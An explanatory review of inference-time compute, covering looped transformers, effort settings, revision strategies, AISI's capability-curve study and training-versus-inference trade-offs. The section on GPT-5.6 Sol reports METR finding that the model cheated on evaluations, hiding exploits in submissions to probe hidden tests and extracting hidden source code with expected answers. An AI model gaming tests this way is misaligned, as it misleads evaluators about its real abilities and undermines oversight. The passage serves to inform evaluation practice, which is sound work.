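Recurrent-depth models, or looped transformers, can give a token more computation than a standard network of the same size. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Two layers process the input, a core of four layers runs as many times as the user wants, and two more layers produce the token probabilities. Each pass through the core, or loop, starts from the previous loop's state and a fresh copy of the processed input. With 32 loops, a token goes through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

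The team randomly varied the number of loops during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at different depths. Two early runs failed. In one, the internal states of all the tokens became almost identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run succeeded after the team changed the normalisation and lowered the learning rate.

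Scores on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%, rose with the number of loops:

| Loops | SciQ (science facts) | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 31.4% |

Accuracy on SciQ improved almost not at all after 8 to 16 loops, while accuracy on MMLU was still improving at 32. On school mathematics problems, Huginn scored zero with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how the grader extracted the answer. Additional loops were also useful for longer when the prompt included worked examples. On a harder science test, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

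These gains took a lot of computation. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, so processing a token with 32 loops takes about as much compute as in a standard 50-billion-parameter model. Yet on most general tests Huginn only roughly matched OLMo-7B, an open model that needs about a seventh of that compute per token. Huginn had trained on about a third as much text, which may partly explain why it did no better. A version trained on the same text with only one loop scored about 2% on the mathematics problems. At the same stage, the looped version, which used more compute, scored 9% to 10%.

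The team fitted the number of loops to each token by comparing the next-token probabilities after successive loops and stopping when they barely changed. This hardly affected the score on a conversation test (5.56 versus 5.63). Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics. The rule detects only that the prediction has settled, so it will also stop on a stable wrong answer.

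Looping leaves no text for an overseer to read. Other forms of latent reasoning add positions to the sequence that hold internal states or blank "pause" tokens. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that these methods lengthen the context, unlike repeating layers. Its looped design uses a gate biased towards leaving the state unchanged, which helps keep the computation stable over many repetitions.

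### Why loops are harder to serve than longer text

Generating longer text requires no new mechanism. Each extra token is an ordinary forward pass, and when one response ends, the server can give its place in the batch to another request. In a looped model, tokens in the same batch may need different numbers of loops, so the chips must either do unnecessary work or regroup the tokens along the way. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that a standard cache stores separate keys and values for every loop, so 32 loops need 32 times the cache memory of one.

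Huginn's design helps with the memory problem. All its loops use the same weights, so Geiping and colleagues could let later loops overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones. Keeping only four loops' worth of entries did not lower the score on the conversation test.

*Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the batching problem. In one test, prompts averaged 796 tokens and answers fewer than five, so over 99% of the layer computation went into reading the prompt. The method gives most prompt tokens fewer loops than it gives answer tokens. After the shallow loops, the server gathers the few positions that need more loops and runs only those.

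Huginn handled 1.87 times as many requests with 16 loops for the prompt and 32 for the answer as it did with 32 for both, and its share of exactly correct answers fell by only 0.09 percentage points. Much of this gain came from using fewer loops rather than from the split itself, since the split setting handled only 19% more requests than 20 loops for both, the fastest uniform setting with similar accuracy. A looped version of OLMo didn't need a split, because it scored 37.95% with four loops throughout, almost as much as the 38.49% it scored with 32.

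The team also built a controller that sets the number of prompt loops according to how busy the server is. It starts to reduce the loops when the oldest request in the queue has waited more than a quarter of a second, and it reaches the minimum after one second. The same question can therefore get less compute when the server is busy. All these measurements come from one graphics processor and relatively small models, so they do not show how looping would perform in a large commercial service.

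### Effort settings, routers and adaptive thinking

The leading commercial models vary the length of their reasoning. *The Thinking Dial*, a newsletter article from February 2026, traces how the controls over this length developed. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet let developers set a reasoning budget in tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 added a router that selects a quick answer or longer reasoning for each question, and GPT-5.2 offered five effort levels, from none to extra-high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had three levels. Claude Opus 4.6 introduced what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons, though developers can still choose among four effort levels.

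*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which by July 2026 came in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each. The Ultra setting uses about as much effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner. A higher setting can thus change how the work is arranged instead of making the model reason longer.

At the same effort setting, a model may write 500 tokens about one question and 50,000 about another. A token budget instead stops the model when it reaches a fixed limit, even if it hasn't finished. "High" effort may also mean different amounts of computation in different companies' products, or in different releases from one company. Comparisons of models should therefore report the tokens used as well as the setting.

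A router has to choose before the model has done any work, and the wording of a question may be a poor guide to its difficulty. Graves gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which is short to state but took three and a half centuries to prove. A model with adaptive thinking can think for longer when a question turns out to be harder than it looked.

An operator can get a similar benefit by trying the cheap option first. Suppose a quick answer costs 1 cent and is right 70% of the time, and a long one costs 10 cents. If a check catches every wrong quick answer, this approach costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents per question on average, instead of 10. If the check misses a tenth of the wrong answers, 3% of questions end up with a wrong answer that longer reasoning might have corrected.

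### Teaching a model several levels of effort

One way to teach effort levels is to put a label such as "low" or "high" in the prompt during reinforcement learning and charge for tokens at a rate that depends on the label. The reward is then

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus rate × tokens

This is the same trade-off as in Graves's training loss, with tokens in place of network steps. As an invented example, let the rate be 0.1 per thousand tokens for "low" and 0.02 for "high", and suppose the model can write either 1,000 or 8,000 tokens:

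| Question | Chance of a right answer, short or long | Average reward at "low", short or long | Average reward at "high", short or long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% or 97% | 0.85 or 0.17 | 0.93 or 0.81 |
| Hard | 10% or 60% | 0.00 or −0.20 | 0.08 or 0.44 |

With the "low" label, short reasoning gets a higher reward on both questions. With the "high" label, short reasoning still gets a higher reward on the easy question, but long reasoning does on the hard one. Training would therefore teach the model to reason at length only when the label is "high" and the question is hard. Niu and colleagues' survey calls this general approach "learning to scale".

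Developers can also train the model to imitate examples. They might sample many correct responses to each question and label the short ones "low" and the long ones "high". This teaches the model what each label means, but it does not by itself teach which questions need longer reasoning.

Penalizing a model for each token it uses also teaches it to give up early on questions it rarely solves in training, because a short wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than a long one. If a few very long attempts would have succeeded, training may never sample enough of them to reveal this.

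### Choosing between revision and fresh attempts

A program that controls the attempts from outside can vary the method as well as the amount of computation. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. Besides the test of beam search against best-of-N described earlier, they compared independent attempts with revisions, in which the model sees its previous answers and tries to improve on them.

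Prompting alone did not make the model good at revising, so the team trained it to revise. They sampled 64 solutions per question and built training examples by placing up to four wrong solutions before a correct one, preferring wrong solutions that resembled the correct one. Average accuracy kept rising beyond four revisions, even though no training example contained more than four wrong solutions.

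The training examples never had a correct answer before the final one, so the model learned to treat earlier answers as wrong. In use, it changed about 38% of correct answers to wrong ones. The team therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose an answer from the whole chain instead of taking the last one.

With 128 solutions per question, results on the easiest questions were best when all the compute went into one chain of revisions. Results on harder questions were best with a mixture of separate chains and revisions. A plausible reason is that a first answer to an easy question usually needs only a small correction, while a hard question may need a different approach.

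To use these differences, Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five groups by difficulty and chose the best method for each. With revisions, this did better than best-of-N while using as few as a quarter of the solutions, for example 64 instead of 256. With search, 16 solutions did nearly as well as 64 with best-of-N. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made much progress at any budget tested.

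The saving leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty. The team took 2,048 samples per problem to make that estimate, about 43 times the 48 solutions saved by using 16 instead of 64. They acknowledge the omission and suggest that a system could reuse the samples in its search. Each difficulty group had only 100 problems, and the team used half to choose a method and the other half to test it, so the best mixture for any one group is uncertain.

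The best method for one system may not be the best for another. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question. An operator who changes the model or the verifier should repeat the comparison.

When many questions concern the same document, answering each one separately repeats work. Snell proposes "sleep-time compute", in which the model works on the shared material before the questions arrive. This saves more work when many questions share the material and when the questions are easy to predict from it. On a software task, sleep-time compute helped at small compute budgets, but ordinary inference compute did better at large ones.

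### Estimating difficulty

Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own success rate, which predicted the benefit of extra compute better than the difficulty labels people had given the problems. In real use the right answers are unknown, so they also estimated difficulty from the verifier's average score. This gave nearly the same results as the true success rate, except that some of the benefit for search disappeared at large budgets.

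A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate on a question. If the rate is 10%, four attempts all fail 66% of the time and sixteen all fail 19% of the time. Four failures therefore don't show whether the model could solve the question with more attempts. Past results on similar questions can help, because they show how often such questions are solvable after several failures.

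### When to stop

With a reliable verifier, a system should stop at the first success. If every attempt has failed, whether it should try again depends on how much those failures lower the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose the system has a 50% success rate on half the questions in a batch and no chance on the other half. The first attempt at a random question succeeds 25% of the time. After one failure, the question is more likely to be one the system can't solve, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops to 17%. It falls to 10%, 5.6% and 2.9% after two, three and four failures.

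If an attempt costs 10 cents and a solution is worth $2, another attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success is above 5%, so the system should stop after four failures. If every question instead had a known success rate of 10%, each new attempt would still have a 10% chance after any number of failures, so the system should keep trying until it succeeded. Graves similarly noted that a designer could set his penalty on principle if the costs of computation and error were both known.

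Without a verifier, a system that votes among its answers can stop once further attempts cannot change the outcome. In a planned vote of 16, nine matching answers settle the result, which saves up to seven attempts. Stopping after three matching answers saves more, but three attempts can easily make the same mistake.

### How wrong estimates show

A system that underestimates how hard a question is returns a wrong or unfinished answer that more work would have corrected. If it overestimates the difficulty, it usually still gets the right answer but uses more compute than it needs, and the extra reasoning may even make the answer worse. Both problems are hard to detect from ordinary logs, which do not record what would have happened with a different amount of compute.

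An operator can check whether a router gives questions the right amount of compute by rerunning a random sample at a different effort level. Suppose the router sends 1,000 questions to low effort, and the operator reruns 100 of them at high effort. If 12 wrong answers become right and 2 right answers become wrong, low effort is producing about 100 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions than high effort would. Rerunning some high-effort questions at low effort similarly shows how much of the extra compute was unnecessary. The operator should break the results down by type of question, since a router with good average results may still give too little compute to short, hard questions.

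Bad estimates can be worse than none. In the example with 12 attempts, a program that mistook the easier question for the harder one would give it eight attempts and the other question four. It would solve 1.34 questions on average, compared with 1.45 for an equal split. A program that alternated between the questions, and stopped working on each one once it was solved, would not need the estimates.

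## Measuring performance against compute

A capability curve plots a model's performance against inference compute. It shows how the model scores at several budgets, which anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger budget needs to know. One set of long runs is enough to draw the curve.

### Building the curve

The best unit for measuring compute depends on the purpose. Total tokens work well for comparing budgets for one model, dollars for a buyer comparing models of different sizes, and elapsed time for someone with a deadline. Logging all three, with fresh and cached input counted separately, takes little effort.

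The next step is to keep the scaffold the same across budgets, including the tools, prompts, effort setting, compaction rule and number of answers the model may submit. If any of these changes, the curve mixes its effect with that of compute. Finding a scaffold in which a new model works properly still takes some trial and error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes doing this on a small development set, then running the model on a larger, separate set of test tasks so that the tuning doesn't inflate the final scores.

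The cap should be well above what users normally spend, since a test that stops at the usual budget can't show what a larger one would buy. Then run each task several times and record how much compute each run had used when it first produced a correct answer. The height of the curve is

score at budget t = runs that first succeeded at or before t ÷ all runs

In a hypothetical set of ten runs, each capped at 10 million tokens, five succeed, after 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 3 and 7 million tokens, and the other five fail. The curve of success rate against token budget is at 30% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 50% at 10 million.

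The lower part of such a curve shows how a model performed while working under a high cap. A model told it has only 1 million tokens may settle on an answer sooner, and could then do better at 1 million than the curve indicates. If small budgets matter, running some of the tasks with a low limit is a useful check.

### Testing whether the curve is still rising

McFadyen and colleagues measure growth at the cap by comparing the final score with the score at half the budget:

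growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling of tokens into a gain per tenfold increase. If the score rises from 52% at 5 million tokens to 55% at the 10 million cap, growth at the cap is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. The team treats anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak remaining growth.

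Because the score grew by 10 points, the 55% is a lower bound on what the model can do. A budget of 100 million tokens might raise it to 65% if the trend continues, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What AISI tested

AISI's study, published in June 2026, tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had five runs per task with feedback and five without. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was right, or how many points it had earned if the benchmark gives partial credit, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

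The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, it was prompted to refine the answer or try something substantially different. To prevent endless loops, a separate model ended the run if it classified at least three consecutive submissions as equivalent.

Besides FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria). The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the typical published level, or the highest where published budgets vary, to AISI's cap. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

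| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

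McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical token budgets. This is fair for SWE-Bench Pro, but scores on TerminalBench rose little mainly because its typical budget was already close to the cap. They rose more per tenfold increase in tokens than scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

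HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve, with a 625-fold increase in budget raising scores by about a third of a point. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the rest. The study reports an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath, so some models gained far more than others.

The study also reused results from two cybersecurity tests in which the models always learned whether they had succeeded. One was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent must break into a system and find a hidden string. All ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million. The other was the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and a cap of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at that cap. Of the two that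 had stopped, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

AISI's blog post about this work reports a gain of roughly 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while the paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The results differ mainly because they are measured from different starting budgets. The blog post measures from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while the paper starts at 7.3 million for one benchmark and 16 million for the other. Most of the improvement occurs below the paper's starting budgets.

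The 25% is also probably a relative increase. The blog post reports about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens, but the paper finds only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. A cumulative curve cannot gain more over part of a range than over the whole, so the 22% cannot be percentage points if both figures come from the same runs. The models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at the caps. A relative gain of 25% ending near that level would be a rise from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points.

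Either starting point is reasonable, because TerminalBench's time limits vary by task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours. AISI converts these limits to typical budgets of about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. A tester who has been allowing 1 million tokens should expect a much larger gain than one who has been allowing 7 million.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can lie above an older one's because the newer model solves tasks that the older one never solved, succeeds more often on the same tasks, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these possibilities into reach, reliability, and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens a solution takes.

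Their regressions give the following estimated changes from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
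| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on all but HealthBench, and efficiency on four. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens and so hide some of the savings. The team therefore repeated the efficiency comparison using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on the same four benchmarks, though they shrank from 75% to 60% on capture-the-flag tasks.

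Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on some of the tasks behind these averages, roughly 10% to 30% depending on the benchmark, according to AISI's blog post. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets is clearest on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models' curves rose more steeply after their first successes. On the other three benchmarks, steepness was only weakly related to release date.

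Performance can rise with compute because the system succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve (reliability) or because it solves tasks that no short run ever solves (reach). If the gain is mainly in reliability, an attacker or a customer could often get the same result by retrying at the smaller budget, but retrying won't help if the gain is in reach. Testers can tell the two apart only if they run each task several times and keep the results for each one.

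### One long run or ten short ones

The same study compared serial and parallel compute at a fixed total budget. For FrontierMath, that meant one run of 10 million tokens or ten runs of 1 million. The scores measure coverage, the chance that at least one run solves the task.

| Benchmark | One run at the cap | Ten runs sharing that budget | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
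| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

At the cap, splitting the budget into ten runs gave better results on every benchmark, but on the three that require tools, it did so only when the total budget was large. Ten runs of 100,000 tokens are of little use if the agent needs 300,000 to set up the software and find the fault. Short questions don't have this problem, so splitting helps at much smaller budgets.

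In his lecture slides, Brown describes parallel methods as faster but less compute-efficient. AISI's averages do not support this as a general rule, though the newest models' results come closer to it. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. The advantage of ten runs also tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks.

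Splitting the budget helped far more on Humanity's Last Exam than on the software benchmarks, but the exam's questions come with no tests that a user could run to identify the successful attempt.

Grading errors may also explain part of the HealthBench gain. HealthBench scores are continuous, and for this comparison the team counted any answer above 0.38 as a success. The grader was a small model, GPT-4o-mini. Measured against two stronger graders, its errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten attempts. If each answer should score 0.30 and errors of this size are independent, each attempt has about a 37% chance of passing by luck, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten will pass. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which reduces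 the effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so grading errors cannot explain the gain there.

### Scoring rules that raise the curve

AISI's curves count a run as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. This reasonably measures what a model can achieve, but a user without a verifier receives whichever answer the model settles on. For runs without feedback, the team also computed scores using only the first or last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

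Plotting the score of the model's current answer at each budget would also show overthinking, which a plot of its best score so far cannot.

Unlimited submissions can also reward guessing. On a question with five options, a model that gets five attempts and is told when it is right can always succeed by trying each option. AISI removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

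Telling the model whether its answer is correct has a large effect on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they raised it by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. A test should include feedback if the model will have it in use, as when an agent can tell whether its exploit worked. For expert questions that nobody has answered yet, the results without feedback are the relevant ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, increasing compute beyond the typical budget added 8.3 points without feedback, compared with 15.5 with it.

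### Limits that flatten it

A performance curve can stop rising because the agent hit another limit before it ran out of tokens. An agent that is limited to 50 turns and uses 20,000 tokens per turn will never use more than 1 million tokens, so raising its token budget from 1 million to 10 million will change nothing. The resulting plateau looks the same as one caused by the model's own limits. Time limits have the same effect, and they also penalise a model whose provider is slow that day.

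Readers of published results usually can't check for this. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 papers, developers' announcements, leaderboards and other sources that report scores on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 42 left out the token budget, 47 the time limit and 57 the limit on turns. Almost half did not state how many answers a model could submit.

The study's results also depend on its rule of ending a run when the model keeps giving equivalent answers. On HealthBench without feedback, this rule ended every run before the model had used its 10 million tokens. It also ended 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath. The flat HealthBench curve therefore reflects models that had run out of new answers, and doesn't show how they would have performed if they had worked through all 10 million tokens. Another prompt, or a scaffold that let them search medical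 literature, might have kept them working usefully. On TerminalBench, however, 34% of the runs without feedback reached the token limit.

A simple safeguard is to report both growth at the cap and the share of failed runs that reached it. If hardly any did, something other than the budget stopped nearly all of them, and the tester should look for the cause.

### Too few tasks

Growth at the cap depends only on successes in the last doubling of the budget, and there may be very few. AISI's FrontierMath set had 12 tasks, which gives 60 runs per model in each condition. A single late success adds 1.7 points, equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, which moves the model from no growth to well above the 1-point threshold. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and 500 runs, two late successes are enough to cross the threshold.

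Chance can also hide real growth. If the true curve rises by 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, 60 independent runs will show no successes in the last doubling about 58% of the time. Runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure is probably higher. A reader can learn more from the number of late successes, and the number of tasks they came from, than from the growth figure alone. Adding new tasks usually helps more than repeating existing ones.

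METR has a similar difficulty with time horizons. It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time skilled people need for each task. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for recent models. But as The Decoder points out, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

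### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can distort a measurement even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously run with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

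METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring cheating runs makes an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. If a model succeeds honestly in two of six runs, fails one and cheats in three, its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 83% if they count as successes and 67% if they are left out. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all of GPT-5.6 Sol's data on several of the long tasks that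 mattered most for the estimate.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

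A larger budget gives a model more time to solve a task and also more time to find a flaw in the test. Part of a rising capability curve could therefore come from cheating, especially at the high end, where transcripts are very long and few people read them. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Testers who plot a capability curve should check runs this way, particularly those that succeed late, and plot a second curve that counts cheating runs as failures. If they find a flaw in a task, fixing and rerunning the task gives a better answer than any rule for scoring the old runs. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

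### Brown's case for publishing curves

Many benchmarks still report one number per model. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that this obscures what models can do, because they score higher when they use more compute through longer reasoning, scaffolds and groups of agents. He proposes publishing performance against compute, and proposes a similar change to the frameworks developers use to judge dangerous capabilities.

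An invented comparison shows what a single score can hide:

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 30% |
| $10 | 45% | 45% |
| $100 | 50% | 60% |

A leaderboard that allows $1 per task ranks model A first, and one that allows $100 ranks model B first. Both rankings are correct, but a buyer with a hard problem and a large budget would choose the wrong model by relying on the $1 leaderboard. The curves also show that each tenfold increase in spending adds 15 points to B's score and only 5 to A's, which neither leaderboard reports.

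Brown gives a second reason in his lecture slides. A capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so expensive runs show in advance what will later be cheap. The figures are illustrative, and the length of the warning depends on how fast prices fall, but the argument holds as long as prices fall at all. AISI makes the same point about capabilities that are currently too expensive for most users.

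Some reporting now takes compute into account. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms competing models while using fewer tokens and, by the company's estimate, costing less. This claim covers only the settings the developer chose to compare. A curve of performance against compute would also show whether a competitor overtakes the model at a higher budget.

The choice of axis can change how models rank on a performance curve, since a small model may look inefficient in tokens but economical in dollars. A developer can also spend the same $100 on one long run, ten short ones or a team of subagents, and each may give a different curve. Reporting the best result at each budget comes closest to what a skilled user could achieve, but it encourages developers to try many arrangements on the test tasks and publish the luckiest result. AISI instead used one simple arrangement for every model. This makes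 the comparison fair, but the curves are only a lower bound on what each model could achieve with more careful work.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. AISI's design for SWE-Bench Pro allowed 100 tasks, ten runs per task and 30 million tokens per run, or up to 30 billion tokens for each model, although many runs ended early. Testers can save money by stopping each run at its first verified success and by using the highest cap only on tasks still unsolved. A small organisation could also publish scores at three or four stated budgets instead of a full curve, as long as the highest budget is large enough to show whether the score is still rising.

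Time is harder to save. Brown notes that if a model can work for months, the only sure way to learn what it will do after a month is to run it for a month. By then the developer may have released a successor. AISI is developing methods to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It is also trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking when the set of tasks a model can solve stops growing. Both would reduce the testing needed to plot performance against compute, but AISI still lists forecasting as an open question. Forecasts would be most valuable for the longest tasks, where testers have the fewest completed runs to check them against.

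## Comparing inference compute with training compute

A developer who wants better answers can train a better model or let an existing one compute for longer. The exchange rate between the two is the factor by which inference compute must rise to offset a given cut in training compute. Researchers usually state it in orders of magnitude, so at a rate of two to one, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 100 times as much inference compute per question to do equally well.

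The rate compares multiples, but the same multiple represents far more operations in training than in a single answer. The earlier model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10¹⁴ operations for a thousand-token answer. If its training took 10²⁵ operations and the rate is two to one, it could match a model trained with 10²⁶ by using 10¹⁶ per answer. The extra training would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as 9 billion of the longer answers. Someone with one hard question would therefore use less compute by spending more on inference, while a company that expects 100 billion questions would use less by training more.

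### From Hex to language models

The cleanest estimate comes from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained versions of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to play it. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before it plays, so a larger search uses more inference compute. With ten times the training compute, it could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Each order of magnitude of training compute therefore replaced about 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

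In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended this experiment for Epoch AI. They found that the rate at which search could replace training depended on how well the program played, until perfect play, where the trade-off ended. For weak players, it took slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search to replace one of training. For strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training, because a larger network alone could not reach perfect play.

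They also estimated how far the trade could go for language models of the time, such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

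They had seen the last case only in programming and formal mathematics. The ranges also have limits. A single technique usually saves about one order of magnitude of training compute, and a combination rarely saves more than two or three, because techniques that work in similar ways overlap. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reads the evidence from both studies as a rule that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

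These estimates predate reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify chain of thought, which has since become a main way to use inference compute.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between training and inference. They compared a PaLM 2 model given extra inference compute with a version that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once.

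A model with M times as many parameters costs M times as much to train on the same text, and M times as much per token to run. If the developer keeps the small model, everything saved can go into inference. Training takes about 6N operations per token and inference 2N, so the small model can use

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its whole life divided by the number it trained on. For M = 14, the three cases they tested work out as follows:

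| R | Inference compute the small model can use |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times normal |
| 0.79 | 63 times normal |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times normal |

The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions and when use was light, while the larger one was often better on hard questions or under heavy use. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute barely helped the small model, so substituting it for training compute would not have been worthwhile at any ratio.

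The comparison favours the small model in two ways. The larger model made only one attempt, and voting over a few attempts would probably have raised its score. It was also trained on no more text than the small model, although developers usually increase the amount of training text along with model size.

### A 2026 estimate from public benchmarks

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI, published in August 2026, covers much newer models. He grouped public benchmark results by the models' estimated training compute and by how many tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

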